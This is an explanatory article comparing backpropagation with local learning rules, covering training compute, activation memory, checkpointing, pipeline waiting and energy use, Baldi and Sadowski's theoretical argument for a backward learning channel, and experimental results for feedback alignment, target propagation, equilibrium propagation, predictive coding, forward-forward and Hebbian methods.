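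Many networks also use activation functions with a kink, where no derivative exists. The best known is ReLU, which outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Software picks a slope to use at the kink. Gasnikov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the function |t| − |t|, which is always zero. At t = 0, a program that picked a slope of 1 for the first |t| and −1 for the second would compute a slope of 2 instead of 0. But they add that it is still possible to prove that stochastic gradient descent converges with slopes computed this way.

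### Six operations per weight

For large language models, engineers usually estimate the cost of training as 6 operations per weight per token, where an operation is one multiplication or addition and a token is a word or part of a word. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper about models trained on satellite data, shows where the 6 comes from:

- The forward pass multiplies each weight by an activity and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 operations.
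- Passing the errors back to the previous layer takes another 2.
- Multiplying the errors by the activities, and adding up the results over all the tokens, takes the last 2.

The backward pass accounts for two thirds of the arithmetic. *How the backpropagation algorithm works* says that it takes about as much computation as the forward pass, but that estimate seems to include only the step that passes the errors back.

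Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, provides a check. It has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying these numbers together and then by 6 gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the model, estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴. The simple count leaves out some of the work of attention, in which the model compares tokens with one another, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

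In many recent models, each token uses only some of the weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) applies the factor of 6 only to the weights in use, which gives about 220 billion operations per token, compared with 4.1 trillion if every weight were used.

A simple Hebbian rule would save about a third of this arithmetic. Like any local rule, it would still need the forward pass and would still have to compute a change for every weight. It would avoid only passing the errors back, so it would take about 4 operations per weight per token. That saving is worthwhile, but it disappears if the rule needs 50 percent more tokens to learn the same thing. A local rule could save much more than this only by learning in fewer steps or by using less of resources other than arithmetic.

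### Why training needs so much memory

Backpropagation also requires memory. The formula for a weight's derivative includes the sending unit's activity, and the formula for a hidden unit's error includes the slope at that unit. The network computes both in the forward pass but doesn't use them until the error arrives. In the two-weight example, this means storing a single number, 0.462. In a large network, it means storing activations (the activities and other intermediate results) for every layer and every token.

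Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, worked out how much memory this takes in a transformer, the design behind most language models. If each number takes two bytes, one layer needs approximately

sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes

where s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences, h is the number of values that represent each token, and a is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens. The second term grows with the square of the sequence length, because each head compares every token with every other.

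For GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, s is 2,048, h is 12,288, a is 96, and there are 96 layers. Storing the intermediate values for a single sequence therefore takes about 275 gigabytes (GB), or 134 megabytes per token. Korthikanti and colleagues used GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training, with 80 GB of memory each. When a network is only being used to generate answers, most of the intermediate values can be discarded as soon as the next layer has been computed.

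DeepSeek-V3 has the same problem. NVIDIA's report divides the model among 256 GPUs and calculates that, without memory-saving measures, each would need 199.5 GB:

| What each GPU stores | Memory |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 GB |
| High-precision weights and Adam's running averages | 32.1 GB |
| Activations | 131.0 GB |

An H100, a common GPU for training, has 80 GB. The activations alone would not fit.

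Some of the remedies have little or no downside. In the report, reordering two multiplications saves 26.3 GB because the backward pass no longer needs one set of results. Storing some activations in one byte each instead of two saves another 16 GB. Another option is to move activations to the computer's main memory and fetch them back in time for the backward pass. In one test, this reduced memory use from 169 to 151 GB and slowed training by only 1.6 percent.

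### Checkpointing

If there still isn't enough memory, the usual solution is to discard activations and recompute them, a technique known as checkpointing. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) brought it to deep learning from earlier work on automatic differentiation. The method divides the layers into segments and stores only the activations at the end of each segment. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program reruns that part of the forward pass from the stored values, uses the results, and discards them.

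Suppose a network has 100 layers of equal size. Storing all the activations takes 100 layers' worth of memory. With ten segments of ten layers, the program stores ten sets of boundary activations and needs room for ten more while it works on a segment, for a total of 20. In general, n layers in k segments need about k + n/k layers' worth of memory, which is smallest when k is the square root of n. Chen and colleagues used this approach to reduce the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

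The gradient stays the same, but the program now runs most of the forward pass twice. This adds about 2 operations per weight per token to the original 6, or 33 percent. Korthikanti and colleagues measured the effect on one layer of a 22-billion-weight transformer:

| Approach | Forward | Backward | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 7.7 ms | 11.9 ms | None |
| Recompute the whole layer | 7.7 ms | 19.5 ms | 39% |
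| Recompute only part of attention | 7.7 ms | 13.2 ms | 7% |

The selective approach works because some results take a lot of memory to store but little arithmetic to recompute. In GPT-3, the comparisons between tokens account for 70 percent of the stored activations, and recomputing them adds only 2.7 percent to the arithmetic.

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *TapeSAC* that the largest models still require checkpointing, even when engineers use every available way to divide a model among GPUs. They found that standard software reruns whole blocks, including operations whose results the backward pass never uses. Their system recomputes only what the backward pass needs and chooses what to store based on measured times. Compared with recomputing everything, it shortened each training step by 6.3 percent for a 27-billion-weight model and 13.9 percent for a 35-billion-weight one.

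Accepting an approximate gradient can save more. Ahmed and Oyallon (2026), in *Know What You Need*, recomputed only the most important two thirds of the components in some or all layers of a small language model. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 1.2 to 2.5 percent. That is a real loss of quality, but the result suggests that much of the information in an exact gradient isn't essential.

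### Waiting for the error

The first layer can't learn from an example until the signal has passed through every later layer and the error has come back. This doesn't matter much on a single chip, which can always work on whichever layer is next. But it leaves GPUs idle when engineers spread a large model's layers over many of them, as they often do. If eight GPUs each hold an eighth of the layers and one batch passes through at a time, each GPU is idle seven eighths of the time.

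The solution is to split the batch into pieces and send them through one after another, like products on an assembly line. With p GPUs in the line and m pieces, and equal work at every stage, each GPU is busy for m time slots out of m + p − 1. The idle fraction is therefore

(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

Korthikanti and colleagues tested a model with a trillion weights, dividing its layers into 64 stages and each batch into 512 pieces. By this formula, each stage would be idle for 63 of 575 slots, or 11 percent of the time. Using more pieces would reduce the idle time, but would require a larger batch or use each chip less efficiently.

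Waiting also takes memory, because a stage has to keep the activations for each piece until the error for that piece returns. In the trillion-weight model, the first stage held only two of the 128 layers, but it had to store activations for 64 pieces at once to keep all the stages busy. That is as many activations as all 128 layers produce for one piece.

A learning rule that needed no error from later layers could avoid both the memory and the waiting problems, because each stage could update its weights as soon as a piece of the data had passed through, then discard the activations. Such local rules might also save a third of the arithmetic, but the possible savings in memory and waiting are a stronger reason to look for them.

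### Moving data and using energy

Moving a number often takes far more energy than calculating with it. Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, compiled figures for the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Action | Energy |
|---|---|
| One operation in a matrix multiplication | 0.70 pJ |
| Moving one byte within a processor core's own memory | 12.7 pJ |
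| Moving one byte to or from the chip's shared cache | 37.7 pJ |
| Moving one byte between GPUs | 64 pJ |
| Moving one byte to or from the GPU's main memory | 105 pJ |

Fetching a two-byte weight from main memory takes 210 pJ. Using it for one token in the forward pass takes 2 operations, or 1.4 pJ, so the chip has to use the weight for 150 tokens before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. Training can do this easily because each step processes many tokens with the same weights, but a system that learned from one token at a time would use nearly all its energy fetching and storing weights.

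Activations are different for every token, so the energy used to store them can't be spread across tokens in the same way. Even so, storing them takes less energy than recomputing them. At the A100's rates, writing GPT-3's 134 megabytes per token to main memory and reading them back would take about 0.03 joules, while recomputing them with a second forward pass would take about 0.25 joules for the arithmetic alone. Checkpointing therefore saves memory but uses more energy, and people use it because GPUs don't have enough memory to store all the activations.

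Karfakis and colleagues' model of energy use supports this. They simulated training a 70-billion-weight model on 64 GPUs and found that doubling each GPU's memory would cut the energy by 28 percent if the training setup were changed to use the extra memory, partly because recomputation would become unnecessary. With the setup unchanged, doubling the memory, its speed or the GPU's computing speed saved no more than 6 percent.

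The Apertus developers estimate that the whole training run for their 70-billion-weight model used about 5 gigawatt-hours (GWh), based on 4,096 GPUs running for 90 days at an assumed 560 watts each. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) uses the same method to estimate that further training of this model and a smaller one used another 1.1 GWh.

These figures leave out much of the equipment around the GPUs. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power of the GPUs that trained Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, and multiplied it by 2.09 to allow for other hardware and cooling. They estimate that the main training run used 1.4 GWh, of which the GPUs would account for about 0.7 GWh. Experiments and failed runs, which this figure excludes, made up 82 percent of the computing time for the whole Olmo 3 project, not counting the generation of training data.

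Training Apertus on 15 trillion tokens used 5 GWh, or 1.2 joules per token. A training step that averaged the gradient over four million tokens would therefore use about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. At the A100's 0.70 pJ per operation, the arithmetic would account for only about a quarter of this energy. The comparison is rough because Apertus ran on newer chips, but it suggests that most of the energy went to moving data, keeping the chips powered and other overheads.

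## Can a purely local rule match backpropagation in theory?

A learning rule that needed no error from later layers would save memory and waiting time, but it could replace backpropagation only if it found equally good weights. Baldi and Sadowski argue that no such rule can do this in general, because the best weights for a hidden layer depend on information that never reaches that layer.

Baldi and Sadowski consider networks where every hidden layer follows an unsupervised local rule and only the output layer can use the targets. They trained networks on every yes-or-no function of two or three inputs, using the simple Hebb rule, Oja's rule and a rule of their own, and counted a function as learned if any random start succeeded. Networks with one hidden layer learned all 16 functions of two inputs, including XOR. They also learned all 256 functions of three inputs, while a single unit learned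 only 104 of these. Baldi and Sadowski warn that these results raise false hopes about larger problems.

### Why a hidden weight needs the target

For each training example, the derivative for a hidden weight is −BᵢOⱼ. The sending unit's activity, Oⱼ, comes from the inputs, but the receiving unit's error, Bᵢ, also depends on the targets and the later weights. At an optimum, the derivative averages to zero over all the examples, and whether it does depends on the targets. A purely local rule sets the hidden weights from the inputs alone. Changing all the targets would usually change the best hidden weights, but the rule would still produce the same ones.

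The two inputs in the earlier example have variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If they feed one linear hidden unit, which feeds one linear output unit, Oja's rule gives the hidden unit weights of 0.71 and 0.71. If the target is x₁ + x₂, the output unit can match it exactly with these weights. If the target is x₁ − 0.5x₂, the best output weight is 0.35, which leaves an error of 0.75(x₁ − x₂). The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two hidden weights are then −0.053 and 0.053, so the loss would fall if the first weight rose and the second fell, but Oja's rule leaves both unchanged.

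A different local rule would not solve the problem, because any purely local rule that starts from the same weights and receives the same inputs will produce the same hidden weights for both targets. The first target requires hidden weights in the ratio 1 to 1, while the second requires 2 to −1.

Prada, Matsumoto and Mali (2026), in *SpatialPC*, make a similar argument about individual weight changes. With squared error, moving the target to the opposite side of the output, at the same distance, reverses the sign of every derivative in the network. The earlier two-weight chain had an output of 0.924, a target of 0 and a derivative of 1.454 for the first weight. If the target were 1.848, that derivative would be −1.454. The input, the hidden activity and the weight are the same in both cases, so a purely local rule makes the same change, which can't be right for both.

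### The backward learning channel

Baldi and Sadowski conclude that any physical system that reaches an optimum must have a channel that carries information about the targets back to the hidden weights. In the simplest case, the channel delivers one message to each hidden unit, as in backpropagation. They show that sending this message is equivalent to giving the unit a target, which Rosenblatt and Widrow had lacked. In backpropagation, the implied target is the unit's activity plus its error. For the hidden unit in the two-weight chain, that is 0.462 − 1.454, or about −0.99.

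The Boltzmann machine's local rule is only an apparent counterexample, because the machine's ordinary connections serve as the channel. They work in both directions, so they carry information from the visible units to the hidden units while the network settles.

In other systems, the information could travel backward along the forward connections, perhaps as a chemical signal where the forward signal is electrical. It could also use separate connections, running either directly from the output to each layer or one layer at a time. The channel doesn't have to copy the forward weights, since Baldi and colleagues found that fixed random backward weights work almost as well. They later showed in simulations that the channel can use the same kind of nonlinear units as the forward pass and adapt its own connections with the same algorithm, so it needs no specialised hardware.

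Any such channel takes time. If units can exchange signals only with their neighbours, information about the target takes 65,535 steps to travel along a chain of 65,536 units. Prada and colleagues folded a chain of this length into a 256 × 256 square and connected some of the units that had become neighbours. The network could still perform 65,535 operations in sequence, but the target information could reach every unit within 258 steps. They prove that the minimum number of steps grows with the square root of the number of units in a flat layout, and with the cube root in a three-dimensional one. An accurate error can take longer to arrive than the first information about the target, because it also includes contributions from longer routes.

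### Rate and improvement

Baldi and Sadowski then compared how efficiently different methods send information back. For small steps of a given length, the fall in the loss depends on the cosine of the angle between the step and the steepest downhill direction. The cosine is 1 if the step goes straight downhill and 0 if it goes sideways. They call this the improvement.

A gradient for W weights, with D bits for each number, contains WD bits, and nearly all of them describe its direction. The rate of a channel is the number of bits about the gradient that each weight receives, divided by the number of operations per weight needed to supply them. A forward pass counts as one operation per weight, and so does a backward pass. The main results, for a network with N units, are:

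| Method | Bits per weight | Operations per weight | Rate | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change all weights at random once, and record whether the loss fell | 1/W | 1 | 1/W | C/√W |
| Make K random changes to all weights, and measure each effect | KD/W | K | D/W | C√(K/W) |
| Change each weight in turn, and record whether the loss fell | 1 | W | 1/W | ½√(3/W) Σ\|gᵢ\| |
| Change each weight in turn, and measure the effect | D | W | D/W | 1 |
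| Change each unit's activity in turn, and measure the effect | D | N | D/N | 1 |
| Backpropagation | D | 1 | D | 1 |

C stands for a constant that can differ between rows, and gᵢ is an entry of the gradient after rescaling it to length 1.

Suppose a method estimates the gradient of a network with 10⁸ weights by trying 100 random changes to them. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√W with the gradient, where W is the number of weights, so each change has a cosine of about 0.0001. The 100 directions are almost at right angles to one another, so if the method combines them in proportion to their measured effects on the loss, their squared cosines add up to about 100 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁶. The combined direction therefore has a cosine of about 0.001, and a small step along it lowers the loss by about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. The method also takes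 100 forward passes, while backpropagation takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 25 million random changes.

Backpropagation has the highest possible value in both of the last two columns. No method can give a weight more than D bits about its derivative, and Baldi and Sadowski assume that supplying those bits takes at least one operation per weight. They acknowledge that their estimates are rough and hold only up to constant factors, so another method, such as one that uses random backward weights, could scale equally well.

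The rate is a poor guide to how useful the information is. In the third row, each weight receives only one bit, the sign of its derivative. If the entries of the gradient follow a normal distribution, the formula gives an improvement of about 0.7. The other 31 bits of a 32-bit number would raise this only to 1. The gap between backpropagation and perturbation methods comes mainly from the number of operations rather than the precision of the message.

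The table also covers only arithmetic on an ordinary digital computer. Baldi and Sadowski accept that other hardware might need different assumptions. The table omits memory use and waiting time, where a local rule could save the most.

### Exceptions to the proof

Baldi and Sadowski say that local rules fail to find an optimum "in most cases". They say their proof would satisfy a physicist but is not mathematically tight. Exceptions to the failure include a training set with a single example, which the output layer can fit even if the hidden weights are random, and artificial data built so that the right hidden weights depend only on the inputs.

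The first exception includes any network whose random hidden layer is wide enough for the output layer to fit every training example exactly, as in Rosenblatt's lookup table. Once it does, every error is zero, so every derivative is zero, and the hidden weights are at an optimum without having received any information about the targets. This doesn't help local learning much, because a network that fits its training data perfectly can still do badly on new examples.

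For the same reason, a network that misses the optimum need not have worse features. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained image networks one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting the next. In their widest four-layer network, this produced better features for classification than training all the layers together, despite a higher training loss. This was partly because the jointly trained network got worse late in training. Joint training worked better in narrower networks.

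Baldi and Sadowski also report, without showing the data, that purely local schemes fail to recognise handwritten digits whatever the rule or settings. That seems too pessimistic, because *Local Unsupervised Learning for Image Analysis* (2019) describes a local method that matched backpropagation on small colour photographs, in networks of similar size and design.

### Objectives that each layer can compute

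The proof covers supervised learning, where the targets are available only at the output. In self-supervised learning, the objective comes from the inputs. For example, a network might learn to respond similarly to two altered copies of one photograph and differently to other photographs. Each layer can compute an objective like this from its own activities, so it doesn't need a target sent back from the output.

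In *Can Local Learning Match Self-Supervised Backpropagation?*, Wu, Delrocq and colleagues (2026) proved that layer-by-layer updates can sometimes be identical to backpropagation's. Their proof requires linear layers with orthonormal weights, which rotate or reflect their input without changing lengths or angles. The objective depends on products between a layer's activities for different inputs, and these weights leave those products unchanged. Every layer therefore has the same loss, and its local gradient equals the backpropagated one. The two agreed exactly in a six-layer simulation, but the agreement weakened without these conditions, especially in the earliest layers.

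This result covers linear networks, where depth doesn't help because a stack of linear layers can do nothing that a single linear layer can't. The researchers also found that in networks whose layers narrow toward the output, direct feedback from the last layer brought the local updates closer to backpropagation's, but this feedback in effect restores a backward channel.

Self-supervised objectives also depend on useful structure in the inputs. Suppose the inputs are 100 independent coin flips and the target is the XOR of two of them. Nothing in the inputs shows which two matter. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) discusses a similar problem, in which a hierarchy of hidden rules generates the data. If every input is equally likely, self-supervised methods can't learn the rules. One local method did learn them, but it received a signal of 1 or −1 showing whether two inputs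 belonged to the same class.

Perin and colleagues compared learning rules with different amounts of access to later layers. On classification, rules that could use information from the next layer easily beat purely local ones. When the network had to reconstruct its input, purely local rules were competitive. This fits Baldi and Sadowski's argument, but it is weak evidence because the automated search was imperfect. Rules with access to all later layers did worse than those limited to the next one, despite having more information.

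### Why the later weights matter

A designer could instead send the target directly to every layer and give each layer its own loss. This supplies half of what Bᵢ contains but leaves out the later weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate the problem with this target:

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The network's hidden units square their weighted sums. Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a later layer would use it to build the target's small last term. But if the lower layers train alone, they fit as much of the whole target as they can. They might learn (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which mixes x₃ into a feature that shouldn't contain it. When all the layers train together, the later ones gradually account for the last term, which removes it from the error and allows the lower layers to remove x₃.

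Allen-Zhu and Li proved that joint training can efficiently learn a class of functions with this kind of structure. They argued, but didn't prove, that layer-by-layer training can't. In an image network, they also saw the first layer stop improving when it was trained alone, then improve again once the other layers were trained with it.

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) also gives every layer information about the target. Each layer learns to respond strongly to images with the correct label and weakly to images with a wrong one. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, studied what happens when all the layers learn at once, so that each layer's changes alter the next layer's inputs. They proved that the average loss falls quickly toward a certain level, but could not guarantee that it falls any further. Learning did slow down in their simulations, but the proof doesn't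 show that it must stall at that level.

They also divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow only within each block. Accuracy rose from 53 percent with one layer per block to 79 percent with all 12 in one block, compared with 86 percent for ordinary backpropagation. Most of the gap between 53 and 86 percent therefore came from stopping gradients between layers, and the rest probably came mainly from the Forward-Forward objective.

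### The best gradient is not the best step

Baldi and Sadowski's improvement score measures how fast the loss falls at the start of a step, so it ignores how the slope changes along the way. Suppose the loss for two weights, a and b, is

½(100a² + b²)

and they start at 0.1 and 1. The steepest downhill direction is (−10, −1), while the minimum lies in the direction (−0.1, −1). A step straight to the minimum has a cosine of only 0.2 with the steepest direction, but it removes the entire loss. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent has to keep that rate below 0.02 to stop a from growing. This shrinks b by less than 2 percent per step, so reducing b to a hundredth of its starting value takes more than 200 steps.

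Second derivatives would reveal the better direction, but large networks have too many of them. Baldi and Sadowski therefore consider only first-order information, and note that approximations needing less computation had not led to major improvements by 2015. Their result shows that backpropagation is an extremely efficient way to compute and deliver a gradient, but not that following the gradient is the fastest way to learn. Adam's popularity suggests otherwise, since its rescaled steps usually differ from the steepest direction.

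## How do local rules compare with backpropagation in experiments?

A rule that gives hidden layers no information about the target cannot, in general, find the best weights for a task. Most methods that researchers now test against backpropagation therefore give hidden layers some of this information, but they differ in how they deliver it and how closely it matches the gradient. Several are local only in a loose sense, because they need extra connections or an extra phase of activity to deliver the error.

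The usual tests are sets of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and is so easy that almost any method does well on it. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred kinds. ImageNet is much harder. It has 1.28 million larger photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, so random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

### Feedback alignment

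Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and others introduced in the mid-2010s, replaces the forward weights in backpropagation's error formula with fixed random numbers:

Bⱼ = f′(Sⱼ) Σᵢ rⱼᵢ Bᵢ

The weights then change by ηBᵢOⱼ, as usual. This avoids weight transport, but a random backward weight has the wrong sign half the time, so it seems as if the method shouldn't work.

Feedback alignment can work because the forward weights adapt to the random backward ones. For example, the earlier chain of two weights has an output of 1 if the input is 1, w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and the hidden unit is linear. If the target is −1, the output is too high, and backpropagation would lower both weights. With a random backward weight, r, of −1, feedback alignment lowers w₂ but raises w₁, because r and w₂ have opposite signs. The output first moves away from the target, rising to about 1.7. But the larger w₁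 makes the hidden unit more active, so w₂ falls faster. Eventually w₂ drops below zero, which gives it the same sign as r, and learning stops when the output reaches −1, with w₁ at about 2.27 and w₂ at about −0.44.

This follows from the update rules. If e is the output error, the two weight changes are Δw₁ = ηre and Δw₂ = ηew₁, so rΔw₂ = w₁Δw₁. For small steps, rw₂ − ½w₁² therefore stays constant. As w₁ moves away from zero in either direction, rw₂ must rise, which pushes w₂ toward the same sign as r.

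A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each hidden layer through that layer's own random weights. Once the output error is known, all the layers can compute their weight changes at the same time.

### Target propagation

Target propagation gives each hidden layer its own target. A second set of connections learns to reverse each layer, turning its activities back into those of the layer before. The targets come from running the desired output backward through these learned inverses. Each layer then adjusts its weights to bring its activities closer to its target.

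The inverses are never perfect, so difference target propagation corrects for their errors:

target for a layer = its activity + g(target for the next layer) − g(activity of the next layer)

Here g is the learned inverse. Suppose a unit's activity is 3. If the inverse gives 2.8 from the next layer's actual activities and 3.3 from their targets, the unit's target is 3 + 3.3 − 2.8 = 3.5. If the next layer's activities already equal their targets, the last two terms cancel and this layer's target is its current activity, however inaccurate the inverse is.

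A classifier for ten kinds of object has only ten possible desired outputs, and no inverse can recover the right activities of a thousand hidden units from a single label. The original version of difference target propagation therefore used the ordinary gradient to set the target for the last hidden layer.

### The 2018 test on ImageNet

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) gave both families their first hard test in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. They wanted methods a brain might use, so they added a version of target propagation that needed no gradient at the last hidden layer. They also mostly avoided convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image, because separate brain cells have no known way to keep their weights identical. Their networks were instead locally connected, meaning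 each unit had its own weights and received input from a small patch of the image.

They looked for network designs that suited difference target propagation, then tuned each learning method separately by trying 60 random combinations of settings. Some of the alternatives came close to backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they collapsed:

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, convolutional network | 36.1% |
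| Backpropagation, locally connected network | 28.6% |
| Feedback alignment | 6.9% |
| Difference target propagation, best version | 1.7% |
| Target propagation without any gradient | 0.7% |

Direct feedback alignment isn't in the table because its random weights, which connect all 1,000 outputs to every hidden unit, did not fit on a GPU with 16 GB of memory.

Backpropagation also did badly here because the locally connected design made the task harder for every method, but it was still right four times as often as feedback alignment in the same network. Bartunov and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation could never work on ImageNet, and suggested that deeper networks might need more careful tuning.

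A 2022 version of target propagation by Maxence Ernoult and others moves closer to backpropagation by training the inverses to produce the targets that backpropagation would imply. But *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning* (Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu, 2026), which collects published results, lists none for difference target propagation on CIFAR-100 or on two reduced versions of ImageNet.

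### Replacing the random weights

Feedback alignment has more recent results on full ImageNet. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed set of backward weights can carry the error back well, because a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on which later units are active, and this changes from one image to the next. So they gave each hidden layer a small two-layer network that learns to predict the label from the layer's activities. They send the output error back through this small network, which acts as a rough, constantly updated model of all the later layers.

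The experiments used a 32-layer residual network, which adds each block's input to its output to make deep networks easier to train. They also used a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image like the tokens in a text.

| Method | Residual network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct feedback alignment | 44.2% | 0.7% |
| Learned version | 61.3% | 66.3% |
| Backpropagation | 69.2% | 73.6% |

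These figures overstate how well both alternatives can replace backpropagation, because the researchers divided each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. The random or learned feedback only had to replace the gradient between modules. On CIFAR-10, where backpropagation reached 92.2 percent accuracy, going from four modules to 16 reduced accuracy from 72.7 to 60.6 percent with random feedback and from 85.4 to 81.5 percent with learned feedback.

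### Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding

Other methods let the network's own activity carry the error, as the Boltzmann machine does. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, applies to networks that settle into a state of low energy. The network first settles with only the input present. A weak force of strength β then nudges the output toward the target, and the network settles again. In a Hopfield network with smooth units, the rule is

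Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β)(OᵢOⱼ after the nudge − OᵢOⱼ before it)

This rule uses the same difference between two Hebbian terms as the Boltzmann machine, but without the random sampling that made the Boltzmann machine slow. As β shrinks, the weight change approaches an exact gradient step.

Predictive coding comes from neuroscience. In its usual form, each layer predicts the activities of the next, and the energy is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

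E = ½ Σ ε², where ε = a unit's activity − the predicted activity

An ordinary forward pass makes every prediction come true, so all the errors start at zero. When something pushes the output toward the target, an error appears there, and the hidden activities shift to reduce the total energy. They come to rest when each hidden unit's error is

εⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f′(Sᵢ) εᵢ

This is backpropagation's formula for passing errors back, except that the slope f′ is applied at a different point. Each weight then changes in proportion to f′(Sᵢ)εᵢOⱼ, which uses only signals available at that connection.

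In the original two-weight chain with a tanh hidden unit, the exact derivative for the first weight was 1.454. Nudging the output with β = 0.01, letting the activities settle and dividing by β gives 1.38, and using β = 0.001 gives a closer estimate of 1.447. The formula also shows that predictive coding, at least in this form, still has the weight transport problem, because the errors pass back through the forward weights.

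Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, used equilibrium propagation to train a ten-layer convolutional predictive coding network. It reached 66.2 percent accuracy on full ImageNet, compared with 67.7 percent for backpropagation. The hardest earlier tests of equilibrium propagation used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

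The local rules improved in large part because they followed the gradient more closely. Many predictive coding experiments move the output a fixed fraction of the way to the target, which does not in general give the gradient of any objective. This method worked about as well as nudging on CIFAR-100 but clearly worse on downsized ImageNet photographs. The most accurate version compared two settled states, one nudged toward the target and one away from it, which cancels much of the approximation error.

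The method is slower than backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues found that updating the activities about as many times as there were layers worked best. A ten-layer network would therefore need about ten rounds for each nudged state, and twice that for the most accurate version, whereas backpropagation needs a single backward sweep.

Depth has been the main obstacle for predictive coding. The error can shrink as it moves from layer to layer, until it is too small for the computer to represent. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) changed how the network scales its activities and trained residual networks with up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Prada and colleagues cite later work that reached 1,000 layers. No result yet combines such depth with the ten-layer network's accuracy on full ImageNet.

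### Forward-forward

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, sends nothing back between layers. The strength of the response, or goodness, G, is the sum of the layer's squared activities. The layer's estimate that an example is real is p = 1/(1 + e^(θ−G)), where θ is a threshold. If the units use ReLU, gradient descent on this layer's own loss gives

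Δwᵢⱼ = 2η(1 − p) OᵢOⱼ for a real example

Δwᵢⱼ = −2ηp OᵢOⱼ for a false one

This is the simple Hebb rule for real examples and its reverse for false ones. The whole layer shares the factor in front, which shrinks as the layer assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

Hinton's original forward-forward algorithm reached about 59 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, raised this to 91.8 percent with a convolutional network. Each layer of that network is trained to identify the object from the pattern of the layer's squared activities. Like many recent versions, it no longer compares real images with false ones. A closely matched network trained with backpropagation scored 2.4 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 points higher on CIFAR-100.

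Chen also found that artificial data can give the opposite result to real photographs. When another network had generated the labels, the forward-forward network gained on backpropagation as the number of classes grew, and was two points ahead with 50 classes. On real photographs, it fell further behind as the number of classes grew.

Jiang and colleagues have one of the strongest results on normal-sized photographs. Their 16-layer network, trained without sending gradients between layers, reached 73.0 percent accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 87.6 percent for backpropagation. Accuracy rose to 78.2 percent when they let gradients flow within blocks of two layers, and to 84.0 percent with blocks of four.

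The gap is larger in language modelling. To study why forward-forward trails backpropagation, Wu and colleagues trained transformers of several sizes to predict text. They also tried a local method that trains each layer, through its own classifier, to predict the next token. The table gives perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 28 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

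| Weights | Training tokens | Backpropagation | Local classifiers | Forward-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 0.14 billion | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 0.60 billion | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 1.02 billion | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 2.48 billion | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-forward stopped improving between the last two sizes. The local classifiers kept improving, but their perplexity went from 20 percent above backpropagation's to 50 percent above it. Backpropagation with 51 million weights did better than the local classifiers with 124 million, and used about a sixth as much computation, assuming both methods need the same number of operations per weight per token. A local rule might save a third of the arithmetic, which is far too little to make up the difference. These models are tiny, so the table can't show what would happen at the scale of a modern language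 model, but the trend is unfavourable to local rules.

### Hebbian learning on ImageNet

SoftHebb is a modern form of competitive learning. Several units can win at once, and each learns in proportion to its share of the layer's total response. If u is that share, x the input and y the unit's weighted sum, the change in a weight is approximately

Δw = ηu(x − yw)

*Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared SoftHebb with backpropagation in the same network with three convolutional layers. SoftHebb trains the hidden layers without labels, and only the final classifier uses them. On CIFAR-10, SoftHebb reached 80.4 percent accuracy and backpropagation 87.0 percent. On ImageNet, the figures were 26.1 and 58.8 percent.

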